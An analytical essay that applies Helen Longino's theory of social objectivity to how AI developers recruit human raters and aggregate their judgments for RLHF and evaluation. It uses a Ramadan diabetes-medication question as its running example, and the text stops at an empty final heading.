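# Using the theory of social objectivity to design human feedback and evaluator pools for AI

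## Human ratings of AI and the theory of objective communities

Developers train and test AI models partly on human judgment. They pay people, called raters, to read a model's outputs and mark which of two is better, or whether one is safe, and they turn the marks into training data or test scores. A project's raters make up its pool, and the few who judge one item are a panel. Whoever runs a pool has to decide whom to ask and what to do when raters disagree. Finding out what the raters take for granted is harder, because a belief that everyone in the pool shares cannot be seen in the ratings.

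Scientists also reason from assumptions they rarely state, a problem philosophers of science have studied for decades. On one influential view, social objectivity, no scientist can guard against such assumptions alone, and objectivity belongs to communities whose claims and assumptions survive criticism from many perspectives. The philosopher Helen Longino developed the best-known version of this view, including the conditions a community must meet for its criticism to be effective. She wrote about fields such as behaviour genetics, so applying her account to rating pools requires some argument.

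### A question about fasting

Suppose a person with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot how to take their tablets during Ramadan, when observant Muslims don't eat or drink between dawn and sunset. One of the tablets is a sulfonylurea, which can lower blood sugar dangerously in someone who isn't eating. The developer has two candidate replies. In the first, the chatbot says that illness exempts the person from fasting, asks them not to attempt it, and tells them to see their doctor. In the second, it gives them a fasting plan that moves the doses to the meals before dawn and after sunset, explains when to measure blood sugar, and lists the signs that mean they have to stop fasting.

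Three raters compare the replies. Two assume that the person can simply skip the fast, and they choose the advice not to fast, which is cautious and correct about the exemption. The third, whose father has diabetes and fasts every year, chooses the plan. None of them is a pharmacist, so nobody notices if the doses in the plan are wrong. Few raters in an ordinary pool are likely to know both the medicine and the practice.

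The circumstances of the invented panel are real. Most Muslims with diabetes fast during Ramadan, the majority of them for at least fifteen days, according to *Improving knowledge on the management of diabetes mellitus during Ramadan*. Chatbots also sometimes give wrong advice about medication. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) put 23 patient questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in English and Arabic, twice, two weeks apart, and scored the 276 replies against the international guideline. They found 77% fully consistent with it and 12% partly consistent. The other 30 replies (11%) contradicted the guideline or contained harmful advice. Such replies were more common in Arabic (14%) than in English (8%), though the effect of language was not significant in the statistical models.

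Some evidence suggests that models lean the same way as the two raters who advised against fasting. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) simulated sixty users from six cultures, each with a conversation history that hinted at which cultural norms the user followed and which they avoided, and then asked five models 52 health questions on the users' behalf. GPT-5.2 adapted to the norms a user avoided 51.7% of the time and to the norms a user followed 6.5% of the time. However, it scored 47.3% on avoided norms without seeing any history, so most of its apparent sensitivity to them is its default behavior. Ratings or the text on which the models first trained could produce this lean, but the benchmark cannot show where it comes from.

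### From a rating to a trained model

The organisation makes several choices before anyone compares two replies. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) lists them: whether raters apply a narrow set of principles or use their own judgment on broad ones, which demographic groups and expertise to recruit, which crowdwork platform to use, what to pay, how to check quality and how to resolve disagreement. The organisation then writes guidelines, which are the instructions and criteria for raters to apply.

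*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reproduces one complete set of rater guidelines. Sixteen raters compared pairs of AI-written research reports, had to choose one from each pair, and gave their main reason in one to three sentences. The researchers used these reasons for auditing and quality control but not for training. The guidelines named four dimensions of quality but set no weights, because the researchers wanted the data to capture how people trade the dimensions off. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that leaving criteria open in this way is common, especially when the raters are experts. The trained system then has to learn the criteria from the judgments. In the fasting case, the raters have not been told how to weigh caution against answering the person's question, and nobody will write down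 the weighting they arrive at.

The next step is aggregation, which uses a rule to turn several ratings of one item into one label. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual rules as majority voting, averaging and deferring to an expert adjudicator, and objects that the resulting label doesn't show who held which view or why. In the fasting case, a majority vote would record only that the advice not to fast won. An average would preserve the two-to-one split but omit the father who fasts every year. Where a project uses only one rater per pair, there is no vote, and the reward model merges the ratings later.

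A reward model is a model trained on ratings to predict how people would score a new output. It is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The standard way to get scores out of comparisons, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

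P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If 70% of raters in comparisons like this one prefer the advice not to fast, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This gap accurately reflects the split among raters, but optimisation can exaggerate it. In the usual formula, a penalty with weight β keeps the model near its starting point, and training multiplies the odds between two replies by e^(gap/β). If the odds start even and β is 1, the trained model gives the advice not to fast 70% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds become roughly 4,800 to 1. Real training does not reach these ideal values, but it can still turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniform behaviour towards users.

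*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) states the presumption behind the merging, which is that one model can represent many users' preferences by aggregating and comparing them. People who will skip the fast and people who will keep it need different replies, and a single score per reply cannot serve both unless the reward model's input also includes which kind of person is asking. Lambert makes the more general point that the reward is at best a proxy for the real objective. He also notes that RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, in which a newer kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks with checkable answers. A program cannot check advice about fasting against an answer key, so ratings still matter there.

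Developers and researchers also use ratings to test models. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), three clinicians independently rated each answer to questions about diabetes, including a safety flag of 0 (no concern), 1 (revise before clinical use) or 2 (unsafe or clearly contraindicated). *Who's Asking?* (2025) describes a larger study in which crowdworkers gave 7,365 ratings of 491 simulated user questions, with three raters per question. The majority vote was the standard for assessing an AI judge.

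### What an agreement coefficient measures

People who run rater pools usually check their quality by measuring how much the raters agree. Raw agreement is a poor guide because raters who all favor one answer will often agree by chance. Agreement coefficients correct for this. The simplest, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

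Take two raters who each mark 100 replies as safe or unsafe, in two different batches:

| Batch | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | They differ | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all replies look safe | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Half look safe, half unsafe | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

In the first batch of 100 replies, each rater says "safe" 90 times, so they would agree on 82% of replies by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The raters disagree on 16 replies in each batch, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.11 in the first batch and 0.68 in the second.

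Real studies show the same spread. In *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026), three professional raters labelled questions by topic and difficulty and agreed 82.96% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.62. Alomair and colleagues compared the safety scores of chatbot replies on day 1 with those on day 14 and found 83.3% exact agreement but a kappa of 0.02. They attribute the low kappa to a ceiling effect, since more than 89% of the replies had the top safety score on both days. Their kappa is weighted and compares two rounds of replies, so it measures stability over time rather than agreement between two people. Among other coefficients, Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of raters, missing ratings and graded scales, while Gwet's AC1, reported in *Who's Asking?*, is less affected when nearly all answers are the same.

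A manager cannot use any of these coefficients to determine why raters agree or disagree. A low value may come from vague guidelines, carelessness or a real difference in what raters know. Raters may also agree because they share a mistake. If all three raters had assumed that the person could skip the fast, they would have agreed unanimously and the coefficient would have risen.

### From data to criticism

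Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. A hypothesis goes beyond the observations that support it, so the same observations are consistent with several hypotheses, including some that contradict each other. Philosophers call this underdetermination. In one of Longino's examples, researchers find that exposure to a hormone is correlated with some behaviour. That correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who already assumes that hormones drive the processes in which they occur, rather than being by-products of them. Researchers cannot get this assumption from the correlation, so they have to close the gap with what Longino calls a background assumption.

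A rater's data are the question and the reply, and the hypothesis is that the reply would help this person and keep them safe. The words "you are exempt, please do not fast" support the hypothesis if the person will take the advice. If the person is going to fast anyway, the same words count against it, because they leave someone on a sulfonylurea to fast for a month without instructions. The same gap between data and hypothesis arises when the developer reads the ratings. A two-to-one vote for the advice not to fast is evidence in its favor if the developer assumes that the dissenting rater made a mistake or has unusual tastes. If the dissenter was the only rater who knew how such patients behave, the vote is evidence that the pool has too few raters with that knowledge.

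Scientists mostly leave these assumptions unstated. Longino argues that social values enter scientific judgment through them. For example, a rater who assumes that "the person can simply not fast" is partly guessing about behaviour and partly judging that medical caution outweighs a religious duty, and may not notice the value judgment. No mechanical procedure can remove the assumptions, because without them the data would not support any hypothesis. Longino still considers evidence and logic necessary, but not sufficient.

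Longino argues that when investigators try to keep their own values out of their work, as the old ideal of value-free science asked, they catch idiosyncratic values but miss those their whole community shares. Attention checks and rater training have the same limit. They weed out people who click at random, but they would not have caught the two raters who advised against fasting, who were attentive and conscientious.

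So she widens the idea of justification to include both testing a hypothesis against data and exposing the hypothesis, the data, the reasoning and the background assumptions to criticism from a variety of perspectives. A critic first makes the assumption visible. When one rater says "My father fasts every year, whatever his doctor tells him", the other two have to defend something they had never thought about, even though the remark doesn't refute them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper, who all made critical exchange between people central to knowledge.

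Longino (2001), in *The Fate of Knowledge*, gives two reasons to think her argument about science extends to empirical knowledge in general, which could include judgments by people paid to compare chatbot replies. Everyday judgment also uses observation and reasoning, and everyone depends on what others tell them, much as scientists do. She grants that common-sense assumptions have stood for so long that people no longer give them the scrutiny science demands, which is a reason to worry more about a rating pool. The argument covers ratings only insofar as raters are making a claim about the world, such as that a reply would keep someone safe. It doesn't cover a rater merely liking the warmer tone of one reply, because there is no hypothesis for a critic to test.

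### The four conditions in a rating pool

People can criticise each other for years without anything improving. Longino therefore holds that a theory of justification must state what a community needs for its criticism to be effective, and she proposes four conditions:

1. Venues: the community provides recognised places where critical interaction can happen.
2. Uptake: the distribution of beliefs in the community changes over time, in a way that is sensitive to the criticism going on within it.
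3. Public standards: there are "publicly recognised standards by reference to which theories, hypotheses, and observational practices are evaluated", in the wording that Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, quotes, and critics appeal to the same standards to show that their criticism bears on the community's goals.
4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority: any perspective starts with the capacity to contribute to criticism, though a participant can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism or to respond to it.

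These norms apply to communities, and Rolin (2021) distinguishes them on that basis from ideals for individual scientists. The distinction matters here because a developer cannot meet these norms by hiring better people one at a time.

Most pools have no venue, meaning a channel, written or live, in which raters can question each other's assumptions and the guidelines. The sixteen raters who compared research reports wrote down their reasons, which many raters don't get to do, but the reasons went to auditors and not to the other raters. Longino does not require people to meet in person. Scientists criticise each other in journals, and peer review is one of the established practices she recognises.

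Uptake requires criticism to have a visible effect. If the third rater explains about the father and the next hundred fasting questions get the same labels under the same guidelines, the pool has heard the criticism without taking it up. The clinicians who rated diabetes answers in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* received clarifications during the review that they should judge adherence to guidelines by appropriate clinical practice, even where an answer cited no guideline, and should not mark down a good explanation for lacking next steps that the question did not call for. Such a change counts as uptake if a rater's objection prompted it, but if it came only from the organisers it is instruction, which may still be useful. Uptake does not require critics to win every time, because people can also respond to a criticism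 by defending their belief better.

The guidelines are the nearest thing a pool has to public standards. If they leave the criteria for a reward model to infer, a rater who objects has no standard to appeal to. The third rater, for example, cannot cite the instruction "judge the reply by what this person is likely to do" if the guidelines don't include it. Standards can also exclude people. The philosopher Anna Leuschner sees a circularity, because a community needs objective standards to select the relevant perspectives but needs those perspectives before its standards can be objective. Eigi replies that people can share norms without holding the same commitments from the outset. It is enough that each participant treats the others' claims as requiring an answer, so people without professional training can join before they have mastered the profession's rules. Her example is an assessment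 of climate change in the Arctic, in which indigenous people reviewed and wrote parts of the report. This reply removes the logical circularity, but it relies on existing members being willing to answer newcomers, and Eigi cites public consultations in which experts were not.

Tempered equality is the condition that readers most often get wrong. It requires that raters get a hearing, and a majority vote gives every rater the same weight without giving the outvoted rater a hearing. Giving an expert adjudicator standing authority also fails the condition if the adjudicator never has to answer anyone. An endocrinologist who has never treated a fasting patient and a layperson who fasts with diabetes would both begin with standing to criticise, and either could lose it by ignoring the other's criticisms. The epistemologist Alvin Goldman thought the equality norm was plainly mistaken, and noted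 that Longino herself had limited it to qualified practitioners. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, answers that her target is consensus produced by political or economic power, or by excluding dissenters. Evaluator pools are vulnerable to this problem because whoever pays the raters can also drop them. Arzberger and colleagues mention methods that filter out workers with "strong opinions", and the third rater might well look like such a worker.

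### Acceptable to whom, and when

Longino defines some content A (a theory, model, hypothesis or observation report) as epistemically acceptable in community C at time t if (1) data evident to C at t support A, given reasoning and background assumptions that have withstood criticism from every perspective available to C at t, and (2) C's discussions satisfy the conditions for effective criticism. Acceptability therefore depends on both the community and the time. For example, the claim "this reply is safe" can be acceptable in a rater pool in March and no longer acceptable in April, after someone joins who knows something the first raters did not.

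The word "available" leads her to distinguish narrow from broad justification. A claim is narrowly justified when it survives scrutiny from all the perspectives available within the community, and broadly justified when it survives scrutiny from all perspectives, inside the community and outside it. A pool in which nobody has ever fasted could meet all four conditions, argue in good faith about the advice not to fast, and reach a narrowly justified verdict that the first outsider to examine it might overturn.

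Longino warns that assumptions shared by every member of a community escape criticism and, because they persist in a community with effective critical structures, "may even be reinforced". They seem to have survived criticism, even if nobody involved was in a position to object. Qualification tests could reinforce shared assumptions in a rating pool in this way. *Who's Asking?* let raters proceed only if they correctly answered four qualification questions, which two of its authors had developed and validated in a pilot. That is a sensible check on whether people understand a task. But if a unanimous panel's verdict on the fasting question became a qualification item, the test would exclude the people who knew better, and agreement in the pool would rise again.

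Her remedy is contact with other communities, or at least openness to outside criticism. She concedes that the community with the needed perspective may be too distant in place or time to reach, so background assumptions are only ever provisionally legitimate. When someone shows that an assumption is contingent, she thinks the community must acknowledge this and lower its confidence, but it need only abandon the assumption if it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's own values, aims or other assumptions. The assumption that "the person can simply not fast" conflicts with data, since most people in that position fast.

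Specialists have shared assumptions too, so bringing them in does not settle the matter. Alomair's team scored chatbots against a guideline from the International Diabetes Federation and an allied group, which also publish a tool that sorts patients into low, moderate and high risk from fasting. In *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes*, a consensus statement from the Arab Diabetes Forum, Orabi, Elsherif and colleagues (2026) object that experts set the tool's points and thresholds by agreement rather than deriving them from patients' outcomes. In one study they cite, from the United Arab Emirates, the tool ranked patients who later had a serious complication above patients who did not in only about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, from Bangladesh, 71% of patients at moderate or high risk fasted safely. A Malaysian study put the ranking figure at 78%. The Forum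 concludes that clinicians should guide patients rather than decide who may fast. A clinician who trusts the risk tool and one who agrees with the Forum could therefore prefer different replies from the same pair, and each would have colleagues who agreed with them.

The warning also applies to the Forum's statement. Its authors all work in Arab countries, and they counted a statement as agreed at 80% endorsement. Their opening claim is that fasting does not raise illness or death in people who practise basic self-management. They also report that an older study, EPIDIAR, found a significant increase in severe episodes of low blood sugar during Ramadan, and suggest that better education and newer drugs may have reduced the excess since. That may be right, but the claim would benefit from hostile readers who place less value on the fast.

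### More than one correct account

When two groups of specialists each have a defensible case, one of them may be wrong, or both may be right. Longino distinguishes monism, the view that every natural process has exactly one correct account and that all correct accounts fit together, from pluralism, the view that a process, especially a complex one, can have several correct accounts that do not combine into one. She thinks a theory of knowledge should presuppose neither, because which one is true depends on what the world is like. In her example, the development of organisms, investigators who hold the environment constant to isolate the contribution of genes cannot see what the environment contributes, and those who hold genes constant to study the environment cannot see what genes contribute. Each approach produces knowledge that the other could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy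 notes that defenders of pluralism often compare such accounts to maps. A map of state boundaries and a map of population density can both be accurate, because each shows only what its purpose requires.

This pluralism has limits. An account has to be empirically adequate, and its assumptions have to survive criticism and be justified by the aims of the inquiry. Once a community has fixed its question and its framework, everyone can agree on whether a given result holds within that framework, including people who would have asked a different question. She writes that the approach "does not encourage one thousand flowers to bloom", and a field may need no more than two or three frameworks. She also thinks that some fields cannot leave competing accounts unresolved. Estimates of how long the materials in a nuclear waste store will last have to be settled, although she adds that acting on a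 single framework without considering others could be catastrophic.

The Ramadan case shows that raters can reasonably disagree, but only within limits. "Should someone with this medical history fast?" and "how should someone who is going to fast take these tablets?" have different good answers. Raters who prefer different replies may therefore each be right about the question they thought they were judging, and their disagreement isn't a defect in the data. But a reply that told the person to keep fasting through the symptoms of low blood sugar would be wrong on either question. The international guideline includes instructions on when to break the fast, and the Forum, although it criticizes the risk tool, tells patients to break the fast at once if they feel unwell. When communities with opposed assumptions agree on a point like this, it is about as close to broad justification as anyone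 running a pool is likely to get.

Philip Kitcher, Longino's most persistent critic, called her positive account "interesting and fruitful" but her favoured pluralism "unclear and unmotivated" in *The Third Way* (Kitcher 2002). His complaint has more force against her strong thesis, that the world does in fact resist a single account, than against her weaker claim that we should not assume in advance that one account must fit. The weaker claim is enough for designing an evaluator pool, since it implies that whoever runs the pool should not treat a split panel as proof that somebody erred.

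### Knowledge and opinion

Kitcher had earlier made the more serious charge that if Longino identifies truth with some form of acceptance, she has no basis for principled judgments and ends in relativism, which reduces knowledge to whatever a group happens to believe. A developer might raise the same objection to rating pools and ask why a verdict should be worth more because people argued about it first.

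Wray replies that the charge misreads Longino. She still distinguishes knowledge from mere opinion, but uses her four conditions as a social standard for doing so. By that standard, a unanimous pool of evaluators that never exposed its assumptions to anyone has only an opinion. Consensus does not make a claim true, or even known. It settles the categories and assumptions that observations need before they can serve as data. Once people have agreed on a way of describing things, their agreement does not determine whether a particular description fits.

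Wray grants that Longino, as he reads her, does not make truth a requirement of knowledge. Scientists often express what they know in models, and a wire model of DNA is neither true nor false. It counts as knowledge because it has withstood criticism from several perspectives and lets people pursue practical projects. For drug doses, Kitcher's instinct that what someone knows must be true is hard to give up, because whether blood sugar falls doesn't depend on how well the panel conducted its discussion. Longino addressed this point more directly in her later book, where content counts as knowledge only if it also conforms to its intended object. She uses "conforms" broadly, to cover the various ways a representation can succeed. On that version, if a dose harms patients, nobody knew it was safe, even if it had survived every available criticism.

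Wray also responds to two critics who doubt that social influence can improve judgment. (A third, Miriam Solomon, thinks Longino relies too much on individual reasoning and offers a rival account.) Frederick Schmitt finds it incoherent to call the influence of interests ineliminable and then try to reduce it. Wray replies that Longino wants to check subjective preferences with other social factors, the ones that make criticism possible, rather than remove social influence altogether. Louise Antony objects that interaction can strengthen a bias as easily as correct it. Wray replies that she overlooks the difference between discussion that meets the four conditions and discussion of any kind. That seems right as a reading of Longino, but it answers an empirical worry with a definition. A community may fall well short of the conditions, and the definition does not show that coming closer to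 them improves its judgments. Wray's one piece of evidence is the sociologist Joseph Ben-David's finding that decentralised university systems respond to criticism and innovation better than centralised ones. However, academics can raise objections with colleagues and in journals, while most raters on a crowdwork platform never communicate with each other.

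## Deciding what the ratings are for

Whoever runs a pool should decide what its ratings are for before recruiting anyone. A developer may want raters to apply company policy to cases its staff don't have time to read. It may want to learn whether a reply would hurt someone, or to let the public decide a question it would rather not decide alone. Longino's account covers only claims about the world, so it matters a great deal when the developer wants to learn something and much less for the other two purposes.

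### Three roles for a rating

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls raters' possible roles extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters try to answer as the designers would, so the designers have no reason not to overrule a rating they think is wrong.

When ratings are used as evidence, a rating gives the designers a reason to believe something they might have doubted, and ignoring it would be irrational. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a joke offensive.

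If raters have authority, their ratings give the designers a reason to act, whether or not the ratings change the designers' minds. The raters' standing comes from who they are, and they can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A lone crowdworker lacks this standing, but Coyne thinks a pool can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers consent to the arrangement. To the objection that raters cannot have authority over the company that hired them, he replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise them. However, a pool has only the company's promise to protect it, without the statute that an agency usually has.

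Each role calls for a different pool:

| Role | Whom to choose | Typical question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Designers' own labels, agreement among raters | One label, usually by majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | One label is usually enough |
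| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks | By whatever rule is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

For factual questions, Coyne thinks that Condorcet's jury theorem may justify a single majority label. If raters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right in a bigger panel. When each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%. But a false assumption shared by most raters can make them right less than half the time on the questions it affects. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three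 is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. Hiring more people who assume that a patient can simply skip the fast would therefore make the pool's majority label on fasting less likely to be right.

Some roles combine more easily than others. Extension conflicts with authority, because designers who select raters for agreeing with them, and overrule them when they don't, remove the independence that authority requires. Extension also tends to conflict with evidence, because the designers' opinion and the facts are different targets. An important exception is a designer who wants raters to track the facts. For example, a developer who wants medical replies to be safe, whatever the company currently believes about them, should select raters for knowledge. Evidence and authority combine most easily. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that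 people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because courts pick jurors at random.

### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic each described an early rater pool. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an early model. The researchers screened candidates partly on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were best, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers also wrote the guidelines and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room.

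Anthropic's researchers left more to the raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), they mostly let US crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. They selected crowdworkers for the quality of their conversations with the model, did not filter them on agreement, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. They later found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. OpenAI's figure of about 73% measures agreement among raters, not between raters and researchers, so comparing the two reveals little about which pool was better.

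Coyne classes the OpenAI pool as extension and the Anthropic pool as evidence. OpenAI's screening supports his classification of its pool. However, the sentence he quotes, in which the researchers write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences, is the second item on a list. Ouyang and colleagues first list the raters' preferences, and after their own they include those of the customers whose prompts they used.

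He uses the same papers to illustrate three ways a pipeline can go wrong. One is self-defeat, in which parts of the design work against each other. For example, OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers but also asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify, a question that makes sense only if raters know things the researchers don't. His charge against Anthropic is weaker. He objects that its researchers diluted the crowdworkers' judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack, but Bai and colleagues say they used the channel to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

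Fragmentation happens when unclear guidelines leave each rater to guess their role. This could happen with the fasting question under OpenAI's guidelines for its final evaluations. For medical advice, raters had to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness, which favours the advice not to fast if the rater thinks the plan is dangerous. In borderline cases, they had to ask which reply they would rather receive themselves. A rater who fasts and one who doesn't could both follow that instruction faithfully and choose different replies. During training, OpenAI had raters put helpfulness first, so the same pair of replies might have received opposite labels in training and final evaluation.

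Misattribution occurs when a company's public account of its pool doesn't match the pool's design. Coyne considers this particularly serious because a company can appear to hand responsibility to experts or the public while keeping control. If a reply harms someone, the company seems less to blame than it is.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their model had merely learned its raters' tastes. They hired a second group from the same two vendors, without a screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. They also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. This is good evidence that the model had not just picked up individual quirks, but it is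 not evidence against an assumption that everyone the vendors supplied might share.

The make-up of a pool can also mislead, because a comparison may reach only one rater and a few raters may produce most of the data. Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Bangladeshi, so someone in the pool may well have known about fasting. But most comparisons were rated by only one contractor each, so that person would have had to be assigned the one about fasting. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep. A later Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), recruited 324 US crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies, and about 50 of them wrote some 80% of the attacks. Two thirds had a college degree, compared with one third of the population. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports similar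 figures and acknowledges that its crowdworkers may not reflect its users.

It is harder to tell how much companies now publish about their pools. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers for openness, and Stanford University (2025) put the average at 40 out of 100, a marked drop from the year before. The 100 indicators in earlier editions included whether a developer disclosed its data workers' wages, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. But the overall score covers much more than raters, and the researchers revised the indicators for 2025, so the drop doesn't show that companies have become more secretive about their pools. The 2022 papers are also a poor guide to how either company recruits today.

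### Asking for a view or imposing one

A developer who has chosen a role still has to write guidelines that fit it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, which encourage raters to give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, which require raters to apply one view consistently. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters.

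| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt. A developer who wants raters to apply a policy therefore has to write it out in detail. The agreement of 0.78 shows that raters applied the detailed guidelines consistently, but it could have been just as high with bad guidelines.

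Prescriptive guidelines at least put the view in writing, where outsiders can dispute it. When raters disagree under them, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may instead reflect a real difference in belief. Capturing a population's range of views can also take dozens or hundreds of raters per item. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind superior, but they warn against failing to choose between them, because the data then represent neither a range of views nor one consistent view.

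Prescriptive guidelines suit extension, and descriptive ones suit polling and authority. Neither kind suits evidence about facts very well. A pharmacist who checks a dose should use her own knowledge, which a detailed rule might override, but her feelings about the dose are irrelevant. Her guidelines should specify the question and leave the answer to her. It would also help to record which instruction she relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that projects usually lose this link between guidelines and items, and without it nobody can trace a bad label back to the instruction behind it.

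### Where the theory applies

Coyne chooses a role mainly by asking what would make an answer correct. If the standard holds whatever anyone believes, as with the toxicity of a substance at a given dose, he recommends treating ratings as evidence about facts. If a community's beliefs set the standard, as with offensiveness, he recommends treating them as evidence about those beliefs. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter, evidence is the wrong role, and the choice is between extension and authority.

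Other considerations then decide between extension and authority. A company has a reputational interest in how its model talks, so it can be left to decide matters of style, which favours extension. Extension also keeps responsibility for harm with the company. On questions with large public consequences, however, extension lets a few designers decide for everyone, which favours authority. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although who won is a matter of fact, he would have a representative pool decide whether the chatbot should refuse.

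Social objectivity applies most directly to evidence about facts, including facts about harm, because shared assumptions about facts can turn out to be false. A pool used to gather this evidence needs variety more than proportional representation, since a perspective can be useful however few people hold it. A poll of a community's views needs proportional representation more than variety, and the theory applies mainly to the people running the poll, who may have assumed the wrong community or asked a leading question. In pure extension, where raters only apply a policy, the designers are not obliged to answer raters' criticism, although other people may criticise the policy.

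### Disagreement when there is a right answer

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, reject many developers' practice of taking disagreement seriously on subjective tasks and treating it as noise everywhere else. They warn of perspectival homogenization, the risk that some part of developing an AI system unjustifiably excludes relevant disagreement or weakens its influence. Teams can do this when they recruit raters, when they combine ratings by majority vote or averaging, or when they publish only the final labels.

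They want developers to look for the problem at every step, not only in the finished model. A fault is easier to fix at its source, and the team collecting ratings often cannot see or control what others do with them. They also think making assumptions explicit is worthwhile in itself.

They give four reasons why disagreement helps people gain knowledge. One is that people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and methods, so their errors overlap less. Diverse groups also tend to share information more thoroughly, since members of a homogeneous group often assume that the others already know what they know. These benefits are small on routine tasks and depend on how the group communicates.

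Another reason comes from standpoint epistemology, which studies how members of a marginalised group can gain knowledge that outsiders lack by reflecting together on their situation. On this view, a pool that leaves out such members may lack the people best placed to judge.

The third reason is that in open argument, a bias that would mislead one person can help the group. People who disagree expect reasons from each other, and they look for evidence for their own side and weaknesses in the other. Groups whose members disagree do better on some logic problems.

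Finally, disagreement is evidence about how far to trust a judgment. Everyone has some reason to be less confident when well-informed people dissent, and reason to be more confident when people reach the same conclusion by different routes.

Evaluators can disagree even when the question isn't subjective. Medical experts, for example, disagree about how to label clinical data. Fazelpour and Fleisher also imagine an evaluator who sees that someone could combine a model's output with other datasets to expose private information. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so she looks like an outlier in a vote.

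Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on philosophy and on studies of groups, in many of which the members could talk to each other, and they report no experiment of their own on rating pools. Raters who work alone cannot get the benefits of argument or of sharing information, but they can still make less similar errors, and disagreement among them is still a warning. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore propose letting raters encounter opposing views where that would help most, collecting their reasons along with their verdicts, and documenting how the project handled disagreement from recruitment onwards.

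Coyne disagrees with them. He thinks agreement is a good way to check factual ratings and that a single label is usually enough. His approach is cheap and sensible when most raters can get the answer right. When few raters have the relevant knowledge, as in the fasting case, it is safer to ask dissenters why they disagree before aggregating the ratings.

### Questions of taste

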